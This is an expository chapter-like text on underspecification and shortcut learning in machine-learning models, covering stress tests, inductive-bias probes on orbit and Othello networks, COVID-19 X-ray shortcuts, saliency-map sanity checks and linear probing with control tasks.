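D'Amour and colleagues showed that repeated runs of the same training procedure can produce models that follow different rules. They call a procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on the ordinary test. The intended solution would score as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure ensures that training produces it. The asthma rule had a different cause, since learning it helped a model fit the pneumonia records.

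D'Amour and colleagues begin with a standard model of an epidemic, with two unknowns: the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ a person is infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 per day. Yet in the model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 5% in the second. They found that the starting guess for $D$ determined which forecast the fitting procedure returned. Epidemiologists resolve the ambiguity with outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

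Image classifiers had the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated pictures. Much larger networks, first trained on 300 million pictures, were more accurate, but their accuracy also varied far more on some altered pictures than on the originals.

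The team found similar differences among ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies agreed closely on pictures from familiar cameras and less well on pictures from a camera that was not in the training data. The team also built 1,000 simple models that predict eye pressure from genes, where the earlier problem of two inputs that always agree arises with thousands of inputs. Each model used different members of groups of highly correlated gene variants. The models did about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but these scores barely predicted how well each model did on people of other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

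D'Amour and colleagues use the term *stress test* for any test designed to check a contract that the ordinary test leaves out. Some stress tests compare accuracy across groups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use altered or newly collected data. Still others change one thing in an input to check whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the copyright tag onto a picture of a car. These experiments are from 2020 and the models are old, but developers still have to rerun a stress test whenever they retrain a model, even if they change nothing else, because the test evaluates one particular set of weights.

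### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a foundation model learns something new, whereas all the tests above examine a finished model on the task it was trained for. Developers train foundation models on a large body of data and then adapt them to other tasks, often by *fine-tuning*, or further training on a small new dataset. A few examples never determine a rule completely, so any learning method must favour some ways of extending them over others, a preference called its *inductive bias*. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should extend a few examples in ways that Newtonian mechanics allows.

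Vafa and colleagues define a *world model* as a set of possible states and a function $\phi$ that gives the state $\phi(x)$ for each input $x$. In the board game Othello, $x$ is the list of moves so far and $\phi(x)$ is the resulting board. A dataset is consistent with the world model if its labels depend only on the state. The researchers make many small datasets that are consistent in this sense, fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each, and compare the copies' predictions for other inputs.

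Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the prediction for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. When there are finitely many states and every label is 0 or 1, the test gives two scores:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high if inputs with the same state receive the same prediction, and D-IB is high if inputs with different states often receive different predictions. Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicted 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model.

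For numerical predictions they measure how well the prediction for one input can be computed from the prediction for another, across all the datasets:

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\min_{h \in \mathcal H} \mathbb E_D\big[\ell\big(h(\hat m_D(x_i)), \hat m_D(x_j)\big)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures error and $\mathcal H$ is a set of allowed conversions. In the orbit experiment, the only allowed conversion leaves the prediction unchanged, so $\hat I$ is minus the average squared difference between the two predictions. The researchers calculate the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, and plot the model's values against the oracle's. The points for a model that extends examples as the oracle does would lie on the diagonal.

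Despite its name, this probe doesn't read a network's activations. It works entirely from outputs.

### Forces from a network that predicts orbits

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded positions once a week in half the systems and once every six months in the rest, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. One step ahead, the model's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and 100 steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

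The state in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, labelled with simple functions of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. The copies' predictions matched the state poorly. They were often similar for orbits in very different states, and different for orbits in similar states.

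They next fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, providing the true force at 1% of the points. The predictions at the other points were poor. For a larger test they used about 9,000 simulated systems and asked only for the strength of the force. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions for five samples of systems, which they call galaxies. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different formula for each sample, including

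$$F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

The second does not contain the distance. When an oracle made its predictions from the true state, the same search found Newton's law for all five samples.

These formulas show that no short law fits the network's predictions, and the oracle's success makes it unlikely that the search missed one. They aren't evidence that the network computes cosines, because symbolic regression always returns some formula.

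One could also object that the network never receives the masses, and that a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two points from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so that the other points in each orbit differed from those two only in distance. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but its implied law, $F \propto m_1/e^r$, was wrong too. In a small test, they also gave three then-current language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five systems and a few of the true force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

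### Positions on a line and boards in Othello

The other experiments have states that can be listed exactly. In the lattice task, an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of two to five positions, and the state is its position. The Othello networks learned from the move lists of 20 million games. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer and four recurrent or similar designs (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2), which read a sequence step by step and keep a running summary of it. Nearly all of the trained networks' top predictions were legal moves. This is a very weak test on the lattice, since staying still is always legal.

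| Network | Lattice, five positions: R-IB / D-IB | Othello: R-IB / D-IB | Othello, no earlier training: R-IB / D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.99 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.44 / 0.68 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.30 / 0.93 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.90 |

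On the lattice, scores were high with few positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, training on games did not improve the transformer's R-IB, and it lowered D-IB for every design.

Vafa and colleagues looked for what the networks had learned instead, and found that they tended to group together states with the same legal moves. For pairs of different Othello boards that allow the same moves, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46, against 0.63 for pairs that allow different moves. All five designs had such a gap in both tasks. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often misplaced pieces but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. Grouping states by their legal moves is a natural shortcut for a network trained to predict the next move.

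They also report that networks with better scores do better on new tasks. They fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which colour has more pieces, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. They summarised the probe results with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), which rises when either score improves. This ratio's correlations with accuracy on the three tasks were 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96.

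But these figures omit the sign of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives negative correlations of almost exactly the same size, so a higher ratio went with *lower* accuracy. The untrained RNN, which had a ratio of about 23 and some of the worst results, accounts for much of this pattern, but the correlation is also negative among the five trained networks alone. Earlier training on games improved accuracy on all three tasks for every design but lowered D-IB. The published numbers therefore don't support the claim that this score predicts performance on new tasks, though they don't affect the orbit results.

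### Changing the network's built-in assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied by asking why the orbit network failed and whether a different design would succeed. They attributed part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. The network represents each bin by a list of learned numbers that start out random, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a bin's location from these numbers had an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of only 0.86. A network can't calculate accurate distances or forces without accurate positions.

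Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates themselves. But small errors then grew when a network made long forecasts from its own earlier predictions, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this.

Last, they changed how many past positions the network can use. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's position and velocity determine what it does next, and two successive positions are enough to work out both. To look for physical quantities in the network's activations, the researchers used linear probes, which are simple models that read a quantity from those internal numbers. With two past positions, the probes recovered the force with an $R^2$ of 0.999 and the dimensions of the elliptical orbit with about 0.9. With 100 past positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for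 the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses before Newton explained why.

This shows that a transformer can represent the force accurately, and that an apparently minor design choice affects which quantities it represents best. The Keplerian networks also made better forecasts, so anyone choosing a network by forecast accuracy would have picked one that was further from Newton's law.

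The reply leaves Vafa and colleagues' main question open, however, because Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks on new tasks. They only speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar situations. Finding the force in the activations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since all their simulated stars pull equally strongly ($GM = 1$), so the planet's position alone determines the force per unit of mass.

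The fixed star also makes the two-position design possible. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star attracts it. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass ranged from half to five times the Sun's, and inferring it requires at least three positions. The two-position network therefore could not predict those orbits reliably, let alone recover a law in which the masses vary.

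### Whether fine-tuning changes what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to the fine-tuning itself. They repeated the orbit experiment, but also left a copy of the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout to predict the force from one of its layers. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal representation of speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

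That may well explain why the network failed on our solar system, which has only one star, but not why it also failed in the larger experiment, for which Vafa and colleagues say they sampled thousands of systems with different stars.

Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it was. Internò and colleagues tested networks that simulated supernovae poorly after training. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy from the unchanged network was off by about 140% on average. After full fine-tuning, the error fell to 18% because the new training had taught the network the answer.

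Vafa and colleagues measure what a model learns when someone adapts it with a little data, which matters to a user who plans to fine-tune it. Internò and colleagues measure what the model contained before any such adaptation. A poor result on the inductive bias probe is therefore good evidence that a model will generalize poorly from a few examples, but weak evidence that it lacks the relevant quantities.

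In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation by fine-tuning orbit networks on 25 force values per orbit, then evaluating them on orbits with changed shapes and star masses. They also had each network forecast 128 steps from its own predictions. Training a network to output angular momentum as well as the next position improved these long forecasts, even though the network does not use the angular momentum output when forecasting. But better estimates of a physical quantity did not always lead to better long forecasts.

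Long forecasts are a demanding test of a model's outputs. Christou and colleagues also trained a model to predict a swinging pendulum one step ahead from images. Over 400 steps, its typical error was 0.88 radians, or about 50 degrees. A version that forecast with learned equations of motion had an error of about 13 degrees.

### Different procedures with the same outputs

If a model's makers wanted only a function, and the model passes output tests covering the whole domain of validity, then it computes the intended solution. For example, a computer could check an adder on all one million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. But a stored table, the school method and a fast adder would all get a perfect score, so no output test on those numbers could show which one the adder uses.

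Predicting orbits raises the same difficulty. For one planet around one star, fitting an ellipse and calculating forces give identical forecasts if both are exact. With a second large planet, those forecasts would differ, but Newton's law would still give the same forecasts as another exact way of doing the same mechanics, such as one that starts from energy.

Geirhos and colleagues warn against the "same strategy assumption", the belief that a system that performs like a human must use a human method. They suggest never crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results equally well. This is a sensible default, but it can't distinguish between correct methods that would explain the same results.

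Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a case where good results came from an unexpected part of the system. They studied agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to choose actions in simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Their standard for a faithful internal model is close to the earlier condition for agreement between a model and its domain, except that the translation runs from the real system into the model.

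Some agents that worked from images scored well even though their internal predictions quickly became inaccurate. For one of these, TD-MPC2, the researchers removed the components that had learned directly from rewards and planned with the internal model alone. Its score dropped sharply in the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, where its predictions from images were worst. The reward-trained components had been compensating for a poor model of the physics, which could not be detected from the complete agent's score.

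## Checking which parts of the input the model relies on

Researchers need a second rule to compare with the intended one before they can design inputs on which the two disagree. Attribution scores can help them find one. For images, researchers usually display these scores as a heat map, also called a saliency map. A specialist in the subject then compares the highlighted areas with the evidence the model should rely on.

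### Two ways to compute an attribution

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Removal methods cover or blur part of the image, run the model again and record how far the output falls. In their simplest forms, both can fail when the model can use more than one cue.

Suppose an X-ray classifier responds only to two marks, one in each top corner. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if the mark is there, 0 if it is absent and something in between if it is faint, and let the score be

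$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

One mark is enough for the full score of 1, so covering either mark in a picture with both doesn't change the score, and each mark gets a removal score of 0. The gradients are also 0, because fading one mark slightly doesn't lower the score. Both methods make the marks look irrelevant, although the model uses nothing else.

A removal method can solve this by covering the marks together as well as separately, as Shapley values do. The gradient method *Integrated Gradients* solves it by averaging the gradients as a reference picture without the marks changes gradually into the real one. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, each mark has strength $\alpha$ and their sum is $2\alpha$. Each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the mark's total change, from 0 to 1, gives each mark an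 attribution of ½, and the two attributions add up to the full score.

The result depends on the reference picture, so a variant called *Expected Gradients* averages over many references $x'$ from a collection $D$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is pixel $i$ of the picture, and $\alpha$ is drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

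### X-ray models for COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) points out that many of these groups took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis.

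They rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The positive X-rays came from a collection of 408 images gathered from scientific publications and the web, and nearly all the negative ones, 112,120, came from a single American hospital. Their network had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Guessing gives 0.5, so the network lost about half its advantage over chance. When they trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first dataset, the AUC was 0.70. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which includes a later version of the study, reports a similar drop for all ten network designs the team tried.

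To find which features were responsible for the drop, the team computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, using negative X-rays as references. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease appear. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm, the outline of the heart, and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19, and the letters differed in style between the sources of positive and negative X-rays.

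DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, so the model's estimated probability went from about one in a million to about one half. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds more than the letters had, and none lowered the positive image's more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised its log odds sharply. The team confirmed both effects on a random sample of X-rays.

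Cropping every X-ray to its central 75% removed the letters, but the retrained networks did not perform better at other hospitals. DeGrave suggests that the networks had many interchangeable shortcuts, like the two corner marks above, and switched to others. Better data helped more. A network trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and period reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first dataset, up from 0.70, with about a twentieth as many training images.

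Even a good score at another hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts. In both datasets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and the networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex from either dataset's X-rays. A model could therefore use sex as a cue to gain accuracy on both datasets without detecting any disease.

### Showing doctors what would change the answer

Heat maps work less well for skin cancer, where colour, texture and pattern overlap in the same few pixels. DeGrave's thesis includes an audit, first published in 2023, that instead used *counterfactual* images, which are realistic variants of a picture to which the model gives a different answer.

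The team audited five systems that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each system, they trained a generative network to make two versions of a photograph, one that the system would classify as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, independently recorded the differences in thousands of these images.

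For every system, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. Dermatologists associate darker lesions with melanoma, and four of the five systems used this cue the same way. The fifth, ModelDerm, used it the opposite way on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but it had not been trained on such images. Several systems also responded to features of the surrounding skin that have no established use in diagnosis, such as pinkness, hair and fine net-like patterns. Pinker images moved one system towards "benign" and another towards "malignant".

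The counts indicate which features a system uses, but they only roughly indicate how much it relies on each one. Dermatologists will record an obvious change more often than a subtle one, even if the subtle one has a larger effect on the score. The generative network may also miss some ways of changing the answer. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar approach at Google that combines generated images with review by experts from several disciplines.

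### Shortcuts that many models can inherit

Developers now often train a small classifier on features that a foundation model learned without labels for the classifier's task. A shortcut in the foundation model can pass to every classifier built on it.

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version 2025), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the American hospital correctly, but it gave false positives for 40% of the negative X-rays in the collection drawn from publications and websites.

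To find the cause, the researchers used an attribution method that explains why a model treats two images as similar by dividing the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both. They did not need to suspect text beforehand or know where each image came from.

They found similar behaviour in general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as alike partly because of a logo in the corner. When they put the logo on every truck picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. But on pictures of fish, all three relied on the people holding the fish and hardly at all on the fish. The differences between the models suggest that a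 model's shortcuts depend on its training method as well as its data.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) points out that recent medical foundation models improve performance and need less labelled data, but a classifier can still exploit any irrelevant feature they make available. A common example is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the drain to detect collapsed lungs will recognise patients who have already been treated and may miss those who still need treatment.

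Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on features from the medical model MedCLIP. For collapsed lungs, the AUC was 0.840 among X-rays with drains and 0.812 among those without. An older network they cite had AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770.

The smaller gap doesn't show that MedCLIP relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays *without* a collapsed lung by whether they had a drain. Within each group, a drain therefore can't distinguish patients who have a collapsed lung from those who don't, and a model that used only drains would score about 0.5 in both, leaving almost no gap. The drain labels were also unreliable, since three of the five images that the team inspected by eye had a drain despite the label "no drain". Their stronger evidence is that the classifiers'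 confidence differed between X-rays with and without drains, but they ask readers to interpret even this cautiously.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives part of the specialist's job to AI agents. Each agent receives five chest X-rays that most activate one of the model's internal features, with the active areas highlighted, and judges whether the feature represents the disease or something else, such as a drain, a printed marker or the edge of the image.

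### Testing the heat maps

A heat map can look convincing but reveal little about the model. To test for this, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat map after each step. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, changed very little when the layers near the output became random. They mostly outlined the objects in the picture, as an edge detector would.

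Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong features. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore tested whether explanations reveal planted shortcuts. They trained networks to estimate the age of a child's bones from hand X-rays, to grade knee X-rays and to recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class had an added signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

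They called a model defective if adding the signal to other pictures switched more than 85% of them to the associated class, and normal if this happened for less than 10%. They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task:

| Heat maps compared | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
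|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model on tagged pictures, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged pictures, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Defective model against normal model, on untagged pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but the second row is not much lower, so the maps also highlight the tag when the model ignores it. Clark and colleagues found the same fault in 2026 in the watermark experiments described earlier. Integrated Gradients guarantees a score of 0 for any pixel that has no effect on the output, but in a trained network nearly every pixel has some effect.

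The third row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to look only at pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The numbers support this conclusion for Guided Backpropagation, where the two models' maps are nearly the same. For the other methods the maps differ considerably, so the numbers alone are not enough to support it. The conclusion is still plausible, because a user usually has no normal model to compare with, and nothing in an untagged picture would point to a tag. For the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

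They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw heat maps, while others saw scores for named concepts, the most influential training pictures, or no explanation. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a defective model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, so the explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and saw the concept scores.

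*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a common measure for comparing explanations. Explanations have also revealed unknown shortcuts in real cases. Bach and colleagues used heat maps to find the copyright tag that the horse classifier relied on, and Kauffmann and colleagues found the shared text on X-rays in a similar way.

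In both cases the researchers examined pictures that contained the shortcut, which is more likely when they examine more pictures. If a shortcut appears in a fifth of the pictures, as the horse tag did, there is a 51% chance ($0.8^3$) that three pictures chosen at random will all lack it. For twenty pictures, the chance is about 1%. DeGrave notes that several groups checked their COVID-19 models by publishing one to three heat maps each, and none reported a shortcut.

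### The right region but the wrong property

A heat map that highlights the lungs, as a radiologist would want, doesn't show whether the model is responding to cloudy patches caused by disease or to how sharp or bright the image is in that area. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) identifies contrast and sharpness as possible shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays, because both depend on the equipment and its settings. The cat with an elephant's skin presents the same problem. Its shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a heat map that highlights the animal doesn't show which of them the model used.

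For factory inspection, Kauffmann and colleagues used a model that detects faulty products by comparing each photograph with pictures of sound ones. Its heat maps mostly highlighted the actual faults. But when the researchers divided the attributions by level of detail as well as by location, they found that the model also relied on very fine detail unrelated to the faults. After they switched to a higher-quality method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail, the share of faulty products that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

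Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to name the property directly in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. A separate model scores how well each of about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms, fits each picture. For every word, they find the direction in the audited model's activations that best predicts these scores, then calculate how much the output would change if the activations moved in that direction. The result is a ranked list of words for properties, such as colours or textures, that may influence the model.

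To test the method, they trained models on pictures of simple shapes, then audited them on pictures in which one feature had the opposite relationship to the answer. The method identified the direction of that feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between features and outputs. The ranking failed for features about position, such as whether an object is on the left or the right. Heat maps are better suited to those, so an auditor has reason to use both.

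### Testing a suspicion by editing the input

These weaknesses matter less if the auditor uses an attribution only to choose which feature to test. The auditor can then edit that feature, leave the rest of the input unchanged and measure how much the output changes. The evidence comes from the edit, so a misleading heat map wastes some time but need not lead to a false conclusion. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, likewise treats controlled changes to a cue as stronger evidence that a model relies on hospital or scanner information than finding that information in the model's internal features.

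An edit can also test a property with no particular location, such as colour. After the dermatologists noticed pinker skin in many counterfactuals, DeGrave's team computationally shifted the colour of 20,260 skin images and ran all five systems again. The systems responded in the directions the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest average change was in one system, DeepDerm, whose output fell by 0.17. A camera's colour settings could produce a similar shift, so this sensitivity is a practical risk for an app that receives photographs from many kinds of phone.

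Colour was easy to edit, but the team had no reliable way to add or remove an irregular pigment pattern without altering something else, so they did not directly test most of the dermatologists' other findings. An edit can also introduce a new cue, such as the visible border of a pasted patch, so the COVID-19 team compared their swaps with random patches of the same size.

An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. In the example of the two corner marks, erasing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other is enough. An auditor who erased the marks only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model relies on neither. Erasing both together makes the score fall to 0.

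## Looking for the domain's quantities inside the model

Editing a model's input can show that the output depends on some part of the input, but not which intermediate quantities the model computes. To find out whether a model represents a quantity such as speed, researchers record its activations and search them for something that varies with that quantity.

### Training a linear probe

One way to search is with a linear probe, like those that Liu and colleagues used to read forces from their orbit networks. Take a network that adds whole numbers, and suppose we want to know whether it represents the carry from the units column. We run it on several thousand sums, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and label each sum 1 if the units digits carry and 0 if they don't. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

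$$P(\text{carry}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, $w$ and $b$, and leaves the network unchanged. We then score the probe on sums that were not in its training data, using accuracy for a yes-or-no label and $R^2$ for a continuous quantity such as speed.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used probes to look for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe predicted each word's grammatical tag, out of 45 options, using only ELMo's activations for that word. It was correct 97.2% of the time.

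### When the probe does the work

A high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. For example, a probe could recognise each word from its activations and memorise the word's usual tag. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave their probes a *control task*. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained new probes to predict these tags. Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

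| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any set of tags, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there.

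Other researchers accept the need for a control but criticise this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in a control task, which makes the task unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a random network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

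A control task also can't detect when a probe does an easy calculation itself. Suppose a layer of the adding network holds only the two units digits, $a$ and $b$. A linear probe that adds them and compares the total with 9.5 gets the carry right for all 100 pairs of digits, even though the network has not computed it. A probe this simple could not learn a random label for each pair, so its selectivity would be high. High selectivity is evidence that the probe has not memorised the answers, but the probe may still have calculated them.

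Researchers now design control labels to test for specific shortcuts a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict success or failure from a language model's internal states. Success is more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUC than the controls, by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another.

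### Information that the model does not need

A network may not use all the information present in its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. They trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from each model's activations. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense model and 82.9% on the ordinary one. For the other three designs, the two accuracies differed by at most two percentage points.

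Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which had been pretrained on other text. When the embeddings were randomly initialized instead, the probes' accuracy fell to between 61% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was still about the same whether or not the model had needed tense.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which only the first letters of two strings mattered, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. They therefore suggest that failing to find a quantity can be more informative than finding it. A network can't compute with a quantity that is missing from its activations, although a probe that is too simple may miss a quantity that is present.

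*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from neuroscience. When a person looks at an object, researchers can decode its category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a network uses a piece of information by removing or changing it and checking whether later steps change as expected.

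### Features in protein language models

A probe can find only the quantities that researchers decide to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations $x$ as a sum of fixed directions $d_i$, each multiplied by the strength $f_i$ of one feature:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

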